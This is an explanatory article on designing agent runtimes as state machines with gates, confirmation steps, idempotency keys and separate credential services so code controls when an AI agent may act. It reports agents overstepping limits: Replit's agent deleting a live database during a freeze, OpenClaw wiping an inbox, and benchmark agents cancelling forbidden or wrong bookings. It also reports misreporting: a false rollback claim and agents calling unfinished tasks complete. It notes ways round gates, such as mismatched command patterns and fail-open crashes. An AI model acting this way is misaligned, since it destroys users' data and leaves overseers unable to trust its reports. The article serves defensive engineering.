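# State machines that control when an AI agent may act

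## What does a state machine control in an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that works inside a loop of ordinary software. Some of the text the model produces takes the form of tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named function, such as a database query or a payment, with given arguments. The surrounding software, called the agent runtime, gives the model its input, receives its output and runs the tool calls. Developers can build the runtime as a state machine, a program that is always in exactly one of a small number of named conditions and permits only certain moves from each. While the program is collecting details from a customer or waiting for an answer, it can block any consequential action, meaning a tool call that changes something outside the conversation, such as a payment, a deletion or a sent message, so code determines whether the action runs, however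 the model has interpreted its instructions.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a platform where people create software by describing it in everyday language. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change the live system. By SaaStr's account, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, which draws on Lemkin's screenshots, reports that a text file named replit.md also contained an instruction to make no changes without explicit permission. The agent ran the database command `npm run db:push` anyway.

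Most of these details come from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. In a 20 July post that NDTV reproduced, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data, which he called unacceptable. In later messages, the agent attributed the command to panic at an apparently empty database. Those messages are much weaker evidence, because a language model composes such explanations after the event and this one also wrote, falsely, that a rollback would not work. Lemkin then recovered the data himself.

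Nothing in Replit's software enforced the freeze. SaaStr wrote that the platform's architecture made enforcement impossible, and that the development and live versions of the application shared a single database, so the agent had access to customer records during ordinary work. Masad announced three changes: separate development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode in which users can talk to the agent without risk to their code. Replit now states in its documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database. The agent reads live data through a read-only copy, and changes to the database's structure reach production only when the user publishes and approves them.

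This removes the access that made the deletion possible, but it does not provide an enforceable code freeze. SaaStr raised the same objection to the planning-only mode at the time. Data is also still lost during publishing if the user does not confirm that a renamed table or column is a rename.

### The agent loop

Following one cycle of an agent helps explain why eleven warnings had no binding effect. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The runtime first assembles a prompt from instructions, definitions of the available tools and the user's message. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a tool call. If the model returns a tool call, the runtime executes it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle can repeat hundreds of times before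 the model returns a message for the user and control passes back to them.

The model can act on files, accounts and anything else outside it only through calls that the runtime executes, so code at the execution step can stop a call before it takes effect.

An instruction such as "ask before you delete" enters at a different point. It is part of the prompt. Codex's rules on when to ask the user for permission to run a shell command reach the model in this form, as a message near the start of the conversation. Such a sentence makes some outputs likelier than others, which is often enough. But it has no connection to the execution step, and if the model emits a deletion call anyway, a runtime without a further check will run it. (Codex does have a further check, a sandbox around its own shell tool; Bolin notes that tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits.)

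Any rule that exists only in the prompt can also drop out of it. Models accept a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents it, a step Bolin calls compaction. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, apparently lost much of her email because of this step. She had told OpenClaw, an autonomous assistant, to confirm before acting. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) recounts that it began deleting her inbox, and that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue explains that the arrangement had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and her original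 instruction was lost. She allowed that she might also have missed something in the assistant's instruction files.

A gate is code that intercepts a proposed call at the execution step and either allows or refuses it. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, the program, rather than the model, enforces permission rules, and instructions in a prompt affect only what the model attempts. Users can write rules that allow a tool, deny it, or make the program ask a person each time. Developers can also attach their own commands, called hooks. Anthropic says these run at fixed points in the loop without depending on the model to choose them.

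Such a restriction works only when the code recognizes the restricted call. For example, a rule against commands that begin with `git push` does not match `git -C . push`, which performs the same operation. Anthropic warns that such text patterns are not a security boundary around a program.

### Finite state machines

A finite state machine can make an agent's permission to act depend on what has happened so far in a conversation, whereas a fixed permission rule stays the same throughout. The machine has five parts: a finite set of states $S$; a start state $s_0$ in $S$; a finite set of events $\Sigma$; a transition function $\delta : S \times \Sigma \to S$, which gives the next state for each state and event; and a set $F \subseteq S$ of final states, in which the process ends.

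A state machine for an agent that may delete one file needs only three states: *collecting*, *awaiting answer* and *finished*. It starts in *collecting*, and *finished* is its only final state. The table gives the transition function, with the next state in each cell.

| Current state | Event: details complete | Event: "yes" | Event: "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| *collecting* | *awaiting answer* | *collecting* | *collecting* |
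| *awaiting answer* | *awaiting answer* | *finished* | *collecting* |
| *finished* | *finished* | *finished* | *finished* |

The runtime deletes the file only when the machine moves from *awaiting answer* to *finished*. If a "yes" arrives during *collecting*, perhaps in reply to a question about the file's name, the machine stays in *collecting* and the runtime deletes nothing. The table's nine cells show that no sequence of events reaches *finished* without passing through *awaiting answer*. Something outside the table must first classify the person's reply as a "yes".

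*StateFlow* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early application of state machines to language models. A textbook state machine only accepts or rejects a string of symbols. StateFlow requires output at each step, so its model is based on a transducer, a state machine that also emits output. The model is a sextuple $\langle S, s_0, F, \delta, \Gamma, \Omega \rangle$, where $S$ is the set of states, $s_0$ is the initial state and $F$ is the set of final states. $\Gamma$ is the infinite set of possible messages: prompts, model responses and feedback from tools. $\Gamma^*$ is the list of messages so far, and the transition function $\delta : S \times \Gamma^* \to S$ picks the next state from the current state and this list. $\Omega$ is a set of output functions, each of which takes the list and adds a message to it by calling the model, running a tool or inserting a fixed prompt.

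One state machine for answering questions from a database has six states: Init, Observe, Solve, Verify, Error and End. In Init, the runtime always lists the tables. If a command's output contains an error string, the machine moves to Error. A successful SELECT query moves it from Solve to Verify, where the model assesses its own result. The model gets a separate short instruction for each state in which it works. Simple string matching decides many of these transitions, but the definition also allows a language model to choose the next state, which makes the path through the machine as uncertain as any other model output.

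StateFlow's states determine the prompt. In the Solve state, the prompt tells the model to write a query, and the runtime executes the command the model writes. None of the six components checks that command against a list of what the state permits, so if the model wrote a command to drop a table, the state machine itself would not block it. Wu and colleagues wanted higher task success at lower cost, and reported both. A developer who wants to forbid actions has to add a gate that checks each call against the current state before it runs.

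### Four conditions for action

A machine built to control action has to distinguish four conditions.

- **Input collection.** The agent asks questions and looks things up. Calls that only read data may run, and consequential actions may not.
- **Confirmation.** The runtime has fixed one specific action, with its arguments, and waits for a person to agree or decline. Consequential actions still do not run, including the one under discussion.
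- **Execution allowed.** The runtime may run the action. The machine enters this condition only if a guard is true, a guard being a condition that must hold before a transition may happen, for example that a recorded agreement exists for exactly this action.
- **Execution blocked.** No consequential action can run, whatever its arguments and however often the model proposes it, until a defined event ends the condition.

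The last of these, a blocked state, is broader than a refusal, in which the gate rejects one proposed call. After a refusal, the machine may stay in the same state, and the model can propose something else right away. The gates that Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) built for an airline agent in *Reason Less, Verify More* work this way. The model receives a structured reason instead of the tool's result and may re-plan. Claude Code's permission prompt can lead to either outcome. If the user answers "No" with a comment, the program passes the comment to the model as the reason and work continues. If the user answers "No" without a comment in the main conversation, the program stops the turn. This is close to a blocked state that ends with the user's next message.

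Lemkin wanted a blocked state that would end only when he lifted the freeze himself. Refusing only `npm run db:push` would have left the agent free to try another command with the same effect.

### Control state and data

A state machine has a finite number of states, while a conversation can be any length and a database can hold any number of records. StateFlow (Wu et al.) defines a finite set of states $S$ separately from the unbounded message history, and describes a snapshot of a running system as the current state paired with that history.

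Designers keep the number of control states small by storing data separately and letting guards read it. If an airline with 2,000 reservations used a separate state for each reservation in each of the four conditions, its machine would need 8,000 states and would change with every new reservation. Instead, the confirmation state records that the runtime is waiting for an answer, and a stored variable records which reservation the question was about. If the variable holds the wrong reservation, the machine can cancel somebody else's flight even if every transition is permitted.

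### How τ²-bench measures an agent

Much of the experimental evidence on gates comes from simulated customer service. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extends an earlier benchmark, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). In each task, a second language model plays the customer, following a script that sets out who the customer is and what they want. The agent cannot see the script, and the simulated customer sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls. The agent has a written policy and a set of tools, some of which only read from a database while others write to it.

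The airline domain has 500 users, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations, six write tools, six read tools and 50 tasks. Retail has 115 tasks. In the telecom domain, added in the 2025 version, the simulated customer also has tools and can, for example, toggle airplane mode on a mock phone.

In the airline and retail domains, the score does not depend on how the conversation reached its result. Yao and colleagues defined the reward for one run as $r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$, where each factor is 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the single correct outcome for the task. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, such as the amount of a refund. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) gives the same two tests for the airline and retail domains of τ²-bench.

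The usual summary figure is pass^1, the share of runs that succeed, averaged over tasks. It is the simplest case of pass^k, the chance that $k$ independent runs of the same task all succeed. For a task with $c$ successes in $n$ runs, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

An agent that succeeds in three of five runs of a task has a pass^1 of 0.6, a pass^2 of 0.3 and a pass^5 of 0 on that task. In the 2024 tests, OpenAI's gpt-4o scored about 61% on retail tasks by pass^1 but only about 25% by pass^8.

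An agent can get a full score even if it violates the policy. Yao and colleagues give the example of an agent that processes the right return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy requires. The final database is still correct, so a gate that enforced confirmation could prevent real violations without changing pass^1. The simulated customers also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues report a simulator error rate of 40% in the original retail domain, with 12% critical errors, compared with 16% and 6% in telecom. Some runs may therefore fail because of the simulator rather than the agent.

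### A cancellation that should not have happened

The tools in these domains enforce part of the policy. For example, if the agent supplies a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. Other rules appear only in the policy document, so compliance depends on the model.

Suppose a customer asks to cancel a flight, but the policy forbids it because of the fare class and the customer's lack of insurance. The model looks up the reservation, misapplies the rule and calls the cancellation tool. The tool checks that the reservation exists, sets its status to cancelled and returns no error. The model then tells the customer that the cancellation is complete, although the database now contains a change that the policy forbids. Reddy and colleagues call this a silent wrong state, and it made up most of the failures they observed in airline tasks with the small model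 gpt-4o-mini. In the equivalent retail case, a tool that checks whether an order is still pending would have changed nothing and raised an error, which the model could have responded to.

Preventing the airline cancellation would have taken a gate that checks the fare, the timing, the insurance and any flown segments before the call goes through. A confirmation step would not have prevented it, because the customer wanted the cancellation and would have agreed to it. A receipt, meaning evidence from the executing system that an action ran, would not have exposed the problem, because the cancellation did run. Code can enforce the cancellation rule because it is state-decidable, meaning that the call's arguments and the recorded facts settle it, with no free text to interpret. The same gate could not enforce a rule that allowed cancellation for "compelling personal reasons", because applying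 that rule requires interpretation.

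## How does one request pass from input to execution?

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel their flight and give them a refund. Under the airline policy in *τ²-Bench*, the agent needs the customer's ID, the reservation ID and the reason for cancelling. If the customer has already flown any part of the trip, the agent must transfer the case to a human. Otherwise, it may cancel if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the booking is in business class, or the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason. Before changing the database, the agent must list the details and get an explicit "yes" from the customer.

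The benchmark relies on the model to follow these rules. The table below puts them into a state machine, which is an illustration and not a published system. A single call to the benchmark's cancellation tool cancels the booking and starts the refund. The last two columns show what the current state permits, and gates on tool calls and outgoing messages enforce those permissions. Events not listed in the table leave the state unchanged.

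| Current state | Event | Guard | Next state | Tools available | What the model may say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *collecting* | a value arrives | a field is still open | *collecting* | read-only lookups | questions about open fields; facts from the records |
| *collecting* | a value arrives | every field is settled | *policy check* | as above | as above |
| *collecting* | the model proposes a question | no questions remain | *handed over* | as above | as above |
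| *collecting* | the customer withdraws or is silent for 15 minutes | none | *closed unchanged* | as above | as above |
| *policy check* | the check ends | no flight flown, and a ground holds | *awaiting confirmation* | none; code reads the records | nothing |
| *policy check* | the check ends | no flight flown, and no ground holds | *closed unchanged* | as above | as above |
| *policy check* | the check ends | a flight already flown | *handed over* | as above | as above |
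| *awaiting confirmation* | the customer agrees | the answer refers to the stored action | *ready* | read-only lookups | the stored summary; answers to questions about it |
| *awaiting confirmation* | the customer changes a field | none | *collecting* | as above | as above |
| *awaiting confirmation* | the customer declines or is silent for 15 minutes | none | *closed unchanged* | as above | as above |
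| *ready* | the second check ends | the records are unchanged | *executing* | none; code rereads the records | nothing |
| *ready* | the second check ends | the records have changed | *policy check* | as above | as above |
| *ready* | the customer changes a field | none | *collecting* | as above | as above |
| *ready* | the customer withdraws | none | *closed unchanged* | as above | as above |
| *executing* | a receipt arrives | it names the stored booking | *completed* | the stored cancellation call, which the runtime sends once | that the cancellation is in progress |
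| *executing* | the tool rejects the call | none | *handed over* | as above | as above |
| *executing* | 30 seconds pass without a response | none | *outcome unknown* | as above | as above |
| *outcome unknown* | a receipt arrives | it names the stored booking | *completed* | the same call with the same key, which only the runtime can send | that the outcome is not yet known |
| *outcome unknown* | the retry timer fires | the tool accepts keys, and a retry remains | *outcome unknown* | as above | as above |
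| *outcome unknown* | the retry timer fires | the tool takes no key, or no retry remains | *handed over* | as above | as above |
| *completed* | any | none | *completed* | none | the contents of the receipt; when to expect the refund |
| *closed unchanged* | any | none | *closed unchanged* | none | that nothing has changed, and why |
| *handed over* | any | none | *handed over* | none | that a person will take over; what is known so far |

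### Input collection

The machine cannot leave *collecting* until eight fields have settled values.

| Field | Type | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | account ID | the signed-in session, or the customer's statement checked against a profile |
| Booking | reservation ID | the customer's statement, or a choice from the bookings in the profile |
| Reason | change of plan, airline cancellation, health, weather or other | the customer's statement |
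| Time of booking | date and time | reservation record |
| Cabin | basic economy, economy or business | reservation record |
| Insurance | yes or no | reservation record |
| Flight status | one status for each flight | flight records |
| Refund method | the original payment methods | reservation record |

The runtime labels each value it stores with its source. A stated value comes from the customer and settles what the customer wants and why. A recorded value comes from the airline's database and settles facts the airline keeps, such as the cabin. An inferred value is the model's guess or interpretation, and it cannot satisfy a guard until the customer states it or a record supplies it.

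Without an intake step, language models readily fill gaps in a request. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent for engineering simulations and gives an example. Asked to model a cube under compression, with no size or material given, a language model returned a 193-line script that assumed a 10 mm steel cube. With the intake step, the agent first raised seven points with the engineer, including the size, material and load. The agent's state machine moves to a state called ASK_HUMAN when information is missing and returns to its drafting state with the reply. It hands on the specification only after the engineer approves it.

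In the airline example, a missing reservation ID keeps the machine in *collecting*. The policy requires the agent to help find it, so the model looks up the customer's profile. If the profile contains one booking, the model can propose it, but the value remains inferred until the customer accepts it. If it contains two, the field is ambiguous and the customer has to choose.

A model may not stop on its own when a field is ambiguous. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 36 older agents requests such as cancelling a flight for a named person. When only one record matched, the agents acted in 80% of runs. When the search returned one record but reported two matches, they still acted in 54%, although the right reservation might have been another person's. Showing both records reduced this to 20%. Three of the newest models never acted in either case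 with two matches.

A guard in code needs only the number of matches, because it leaves the field open unless there is exactly one. But many lookup tools do not return that number. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 418 lookup tools and found 85 in agent toolkits and tool servers that limit their results without indicating that more exist. For 73 of these, the underlying service did indicate it, but the tool's code dropped that information.

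If a customer's statement contradicts the record, the model needs to ask another question. In one test case in SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark*, a vendor demonstration, the customer claims to have booked that morning, but the record gives a date 13 days earlier. The customer may be lying or may have given the number of a different booking, so the machine stays in *collecting* while the model gives the recorded date and asks whether this is the right booking. If the customer says it is, the recorded date settles the field.

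In the airline example, the machine allows at most six questions for the whole request and two about any one field. When the allowance runs out, the case goes to a person. The counter must not reset when the machine returns to *collecting* from a later state, or a customer who kept changing the booking number could keep the process going forever. MarkovSim similarly limits failed attempts at a simulation step, after which the engineer can allow more attempts, end the run or discuss the problem.

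### From the policy check to the receipt

Suppose the customer booked an insured economy ticket 13 days ago, has not flown yet and is now ill. Code evaluates the policy as

$$\neg F \land \big(h \le 24 \lor A \lor B \lor (I \land C)\big),$$

where $F$ means that the customer has flown part of the trip, $h$ is the number of hours since booking, $A$ means that the airline cancelled the flight, $B$ that the cabin is business, $I$ that the customer has insurance and $C$ that the insurance covers the reason. Here $h$ is 312 and both $A$ and $B$ are false, but $I$ and $C$ are true and $F$ is false, so the policy allows the cancellation. $C$ is the weakest term, since it rests on the customer's own account. Code can check that "health" is on the list of covered reasons, but not that the customer is ill.

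The machine moves to *awaiting confirmation*. The runtime stores the exact call, with the reservation ID, refund amount and payment method, and builds the customer's summary from those values. If the customer agrees to that action, the machine moves to *ready* and the runtime reads the records again, because the flight may have departed while the customer was deciding.

In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who develops enterprise AI products, describes the same kind of second check. A hypothetical employee requests access to a dashboard. After approval, a separate service checks that she is still eligible. If she has left the relevant customer account since asking, the process pauses for review.

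Next, the runtime saves the move to *executing* before it sends the call. Otherwise, a crash between the two steps could make it restart in *ready* and send the call again. Since it saves first, it restarts in *executing* after such a crash, finds no receipt, and treats the case as a timeout. The move also uses up the confirmation. A second "yes" has no effect because *executing* has no transition for it, and the model cannot trigger another cancellation because only the runtime can send the stored call.

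The booking system returns a receipt showing the reservation and its new status, and the machine moves to *completed*. The model can now tell the customer that the booking is cancelled and that the refund should reach the original payment method within the policy's 5 to 7 business days. It cannot say that the money has arrived, because the receipt doesn't show that. Similarly, in Vuppala's example, approval is not evidence of access, so the agent checks whether the employee can open the dashboard and tells her if it cannot verify this.

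### A forbidden, a changed and an abandoned request

If the customer has a basic economy ticket without insurance, booked it 13 days ago, and wants to cancel only to stay at home, none of the four grounds holds. The machine moves from *policy check* to *closed unchanged* without reaching a state in which the cancellation can run. The model may explain the decision, but further arguments from the customer do not reopen it.

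The check must use the right reservation. In one of SASY's cases, a customer asks to cancel a basic economy booking after the agent has seen their business-class booking. A model could confuse the two, but the guard uses the reservation ID in the request to determine the cabin. The guard is less effective when a customer gives a false reason for cancelling. An insured customer who is told that a change of plan does not qualify can make a new request and claim to be ill.

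A customer may also correct the booking number after agreeing: "Yes. Sorry, I meant the other one, in June." The runtime must treat this message as a change, even though it contains a "yes". The machine returns to *collecting*, discards the confirmation, and runs the policy check again on the new booking. The same happens if the correction arrives in *ready*. A guard that only checked that a confirmation existed would allow the June cancellation based on a confirmation for a different booking. Vuppala's example also requires a new confirmation for a different dashboard or level of access.

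Once the call has gone out, a correction can no longer change it. The machine stays in *executing* until it gets a receipt or the call times out, and the June booking becomes a separate request.

If the customer withdraws or stops replying before the call goes out, the machine moves to *closed unchanged* and deletes the stored action, so a "yes" the next day cannot trigger it. If the customer leaves during *executing*, the process continues, because leaving does not undo a cancellation. The runtime must still check the outcome and record it.

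### A timeout with the outcome unknown

Suppose the runtime sends the cancellation call and gets no response within 30 seconds. The booking system may never have received the call, may have carried it out and lost the reply, or may still be processing it. The runtime cannot tell these cases apart. If it does nothing, the customer may keep a booking they wanted to cancel. If it sends the call again, the airline may pay the refund twice.

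One solution is to check the booking and resend the call only if the booking is still active. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well this works in 25,930 simulated episodes with nine models. Six frontier models, instructed to perform each action exactly once, usually checked before retrying. They duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes when the first call had run and only the reply was missing. When the first call was still in progress and took effect later, they duplicated it in 56% of episodes, because the check showed no effect yet and they resent the call.

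Li proves that, without a known limit on the delay, no method based only on checking can guarantee both that the task is completed and that the action doesn't happen twice. The proof compares a case where the first call never runs with one where it runs after a long delay. To complete the task in the first case, the method must eventually resend the call. Every check gives the same result in both cases until the delayed call takes effect, so the method also resends in the second case, and the action happens twice.

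Waiting before checking works if the limit on the delay is known and short. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds before checking led to exactly one execution in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour did so in only 84%, and episodes took 50 minutes on average.

An idempotency key solves the problem at the receiving end. It is a label that the caller attaches to a request. The service stores the key along with the result, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the original result instead of repeating the action. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, compute the key from the action itself:

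$$k = \text{hash}(\text{agent\_id}, \text{action\_type}, \text{payload}, \text{timestamp\_bucket}).$$

The payload is the content of the request, and the timestamp bucket is the time interval in which the request falls. The same inputs always give the same key, but recomputing the key for a retry in the next interval would give a different one. The runtime should therefore compute the key once, when the customer confirms, and store it with the action.

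Changing the key on a retry removes the protection against duplicates. In Li's experiments, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a delayed call caused a duplicate. When the first attempt had no key, 68% of 56 retries caused one. Both retries for which the agent had made up a new key also caused duplicates.

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, compare the possible responses to a timeout in simulated software tasks. Applied to the refund, their results look like this:

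| Response to the timeout | First call never ran | First call still running | First call ran, but the result is not visible yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the same key | one refund | one refund | one refund |
| Retry with a different key | one refund | two refunds | two refunds |
| Wait, or leave the case open | no refund | one refund, unconfirmed | one refund, unconfirmed |
| Stop and report success | no refund | one refund | one refund |

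Under the paper's definition, a retry is justified only if a valid key protects it or there is authoritative proof that the first call ended without effect and cannot take effect later. If the retry relies on a key, the service must still have that key stored, which in the paper's scenario lasts 24 hours.

Liu and colleagues also give a reason to keep keys away from the model. They showed GPT-5.6 Luna the valid key and an invalid one. Luna used the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid key a "candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when it called it an "alternative key string". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time. The test covered four tasks with reasoning switched off, so the rates may not apply elsewhere. A runtime that attaches the stored key itself avoids the problem.

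The cancellation tool may not accept keys. Mansoor and colleagues would then retry only after checking that the action has not succeeded, and they describe the remaining risk as a small window. Li's results suggest that the risk can be large, since a software layer that checked before every retry still produced duplicates in 68% of the delayed cases on services where most actions took no key. Li created those delays deliberately, so the figure does not show how often real timeouts involve them. The airline state machine hands such cases to a person. Some actions are safe to repeat without a key, including refunds in Li's simulated billing service, but the runtime can rely on that only if the service guarantees it.

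While the outcome is unknown, the system should tell the customer so. In 90% of the episodes where Li's agents duplicated an action, they reported the task as completed.

### Two customers with the same name

An agent can complete all of these steps correctly on the wrong person's account. In November 2026, Zhao and colleagues published an experiment using the retail tasks in *τ-bench*, where an agent can look up a customer by name and zip code. The lookup returns the first match and doesn't indicate whether there are others. No two customers in the original data share a name and zip code, so for each of 87 tasks the researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the first, and placed the new customer first in the database. Thirteen older agents each ran all 87 conversations, for a total of 1,131 with each version of the lookup.

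| Lookup | Conversations with a change to the wrong account | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| First match only | 262 (23%) | 115 (10%) |
| First match with a note that others may match | 237 (21%) | 124 (11%) |
| All matches | 86 (8%) | 497 (44%) |

Without the added customer, the agents completed 732 tasks, or 65%. The warning note made little difference. Returning all matches removed about two thirds of the wrong changes, but in 192 of the 497 completed conversations the agent revealed the other customer's data to the user. Most of the 86 remaining errors came after the agent had questioned which account was right. The simulated customer often had no information to tell the two accounts apart and picked one of the email addresses the agent had listed.

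Newer models also changed the wrong account when the lookup left out the second customer. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 11 of 40 conversations and GPT-6.1 Sol in 7 of 40. When the lookup returned all matches, neither model changed the wrong account, but Claude Opus 5.5 completed only 2 tasks and GPT-6.1 Sol only 9. In most of the failed conversations, they kept asking for an email address that the customer did not have. A limit on the number of questions would have passed these cases to a person.

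In the airline machine, a lookup like this would fill the customer field with a valid ID from a trusted record. The policy check would then use the other person's booking, and a summary that showed only the name would look right to the customer. So besides labelling the value as recorded, the runtime has to store how it found the record and keep the field open unless the lookup established that there was only one match.

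Zhao and colleagues also tested a lookup that asks for a street address if several customers match, and returns an account only if the address matches one of them. When simulated customers knew their address, no agent changed the wrong account, which the lookup's design ensures. Completion was 66.5%, compared with 66.0% when there was only one customer. The test did not measure how often such mix-ups happen in practice, and only 4 of the 418 tools in the survey clearly returned just the first of several possible matches. The lookup would return the account to anyone who knew the customer's address, so a real service would still have to authenticate the customer.

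## How does the runtime stop a forbidden action or message?

The airline machine's table lists the tools and messages that each state permits. To enforce it, the runtime can hide tools from the model, restrict what the model writes, check each finished call before running it, and keep the credentials for consequential actions in a separate service. Each method leaves gaps, so a careful design combines several.

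### Offering only the current state's tools

When the runtime assembles the prompt, it can leave out the definitions of tools that the current state forbids. In the *collecting* state, the airline model's prompt would include the lookup tools but not the cancellation tool.

```
visible = [t for t in tools if t.name in permitted[state]]
reply = model(conversation, visible)
```

A developer can write the `permitted` lists by hand, or the runtime can compute them. In *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026), each tool has a contract that lists the facts it requires and the facts it produces. The runtime keeps a set of known facts, updates it after every call, and uses it to choose which tools are visible at the next step. A cancellation tool that requires a reservation ID and a confirmation would stay hidden until the runtime had both. However, the filter checks only whether a value is known, so it would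 still show the tool if the reservation ID were wrong.

Hiding a tool also doesn't stop the model from writing its name, which may have appeared earlier in the conversation. If the runtime executes any function it recognizes, the call will run, so the runtime has to check the name against the list of tools it sent the model. *StateGate* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives each stage of a task its own tool list and requires software that can withhold the other tools. If the software can only tell the model to avoid them, the restriction is again only an instruction in the prompt.

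### Constraining what the model writes

A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Software with access to these probabilities can set some to zero so the model cannot write certain calls.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) blocks forbidden tool calls as the model writes them, for agents that follow written procedures such as a company's travel rules. It blocks a token if that token can lead only to forbidden tool names. Suppose the rules forbid any booking until the agent has checked the distance. Until then, both `book_train` and `book_flight` are forbidden, so the software can block their shared beginning, `book_`. If only flights are forbidden, it has to let the model write `book_` and then block the rest of `book_flight`. It also raises the probability of calls that advance the task.

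This still lets some forbidden calls through, because the software restricts each argument separately. If business class is allowed to Chicago but not to Montreal, the model can still combine "business" and "Montreal", since each value is acceptable on its own. Anand and colleagues therefore check the finished call as well. They also have to rebuild the token filter for each model's tool-call format.

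*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that lets the model write a complete call, checks it, and discards it if it breaks a rule. Developers write the rules in a small formal language. One retail rule lets the agent open an order only if it has already successfully looked up a customer by email and the order belongs to that customer.

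```
repeat up to N times:
    name = model writes a tool name
    args = model writes each argument; rewind any of the wrong type
    facts = read the relevant tool state
    if solver(rules, history + [name, args, facts]) == SAT:
        return the call for execution
    rewind to before the tool name
return emit_error(possible reasons)
```

The solver is a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. If $\tau$ is the history including the proposed call, and $\Psi$ is the set of rules, Agent-C accepts the call only if

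$$[\![\tau]\!] \land [\![\Psi]\!]$$

is satisfiable, meaning that at least one continuation of this history would obey every rule. This matters for rules about the future. If a rule says that an agent must close every file it opens, opening a file is acceptable because the agent can still close it. Ending the task at that point is not, and Agent-C marks such an ending as an error.

The rewinding step, called backtracking, requires the model's token probabilities, which companies selling access to closed models usually do not provide in full. For those models, Agent-C discards the whole call and sends the entire prompt again. Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods using Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the airline tasks in *τ-bench*. With backtracking, the model processed an average of 3,885 input tokens each time the agent called it, and Agent-C discarded 23 output tokens. Without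 backtracking, these figures rose to 6,522 and 498.

Both versions of Agent-C blocked every call that broke the coded rules, because both use the same solver check before execution. Backtracking only reduces the work of finding a replacement. Neither version can make the model propose a useful permitted call. When the attempts run out, Agent-C records an error message in place of the call, and the model receives that message on its next attempt.

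### Intercepting the call before it runs

Interception needs no access to the model's probabilities. The runtime waits for a finished call and passes it to a gate. Reddy and colleagues define a gate as a function

$$g(\text{tool}, \text{arguments}, \text{database state}) \rightarrow \{\text{allow}, \text{reject}\}.$$

The function reads data but changes nothing, and it doesn't call a language model. The same inputs always give the same answer.

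```
for g in gates:
    verdict = g(tool, args, database)
    if verdict.reject:
        return verdict.reason      # the tool never runs
return run(tool, args)
```

One of the four airline gates blocks changes to any record that the agent has not read during the session. The airline's database does not normally store which records the agent has read, so the third input to $g$ has to include the runtime's own records. In a state machine, these include the current state and the stored confirmation.

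A gate of this kind can miss a call that takes another route. In *Guardrails and human review*, part of the documentation for its agent software, OpenAI warns that input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks run only for the agent that writes the final reply. If another agent between them cancels an order, neither check examines the call. OpenAI advises developers to put the check next to the tool that causes the side effect.

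The database can also change between the check and the call. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the tool state, which is reasonable in a simulation but not at an airline. The airline machine rereads the records in its *ready* state, which reduces the risk. To remove the risk, the booking system would have to check the conditions and cancel the booking as one indivisible operation.

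### Keeping credentials in the execution service

All of these controls run in the agent's own software. If the agent can also run shell commands, or a developer adds a tool that connects directly to the database, a call may reach the booking system without passing any gate. What happens next depends on whether the call includes valid credentials.

A separate execution service can hold the only key that allows cancellations. The agent's process sends the service the ID of an action that the gate has approved, and the service looks up the details itself.

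```
# runs in a separate process, under its own account
def execute(action_id):
    action = approved_actions[action_id]     # only the gate can write here
    return booking_system.call(action, key=CANCELLATION_KEY)
```

A command that bypasses the gate now fails because the agent has no key. Replit applies the same principle with its read-only copy of the production database.

The separation fails if the key is also in a configuration file that the agent can open. It also fails if the service executes whatever the agent sends, because the agent can then use the key without seeing it. For the same reason, the agent must not be able to write to the list of approved actions.

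### When the gate itself crashes

If the cancellation gate crashes because a reservation's insurance field is missing, the runtime has no verdict on the call. It must still either let the call run (failing open) or block it (failing closed).

| Call | Gate fails open | Gate fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted by the policy | runs | blocked by mistake |
| Forbidden by the policy | runs without a warning to the customer | blocked |

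Reddy and colleagues designed their gates to fail open. When a gate crashes, the test software logs the error and runs the original call, so that faulty gate code does not block legitimate actions. That is reasonable for a benchmark, where no real customer loses a booking. In a live system, however, the rule would apply only while the gate works. Crashes are most likely with unusual records, and anyone who found an input that crashes the gate could use it to bypass the rule.

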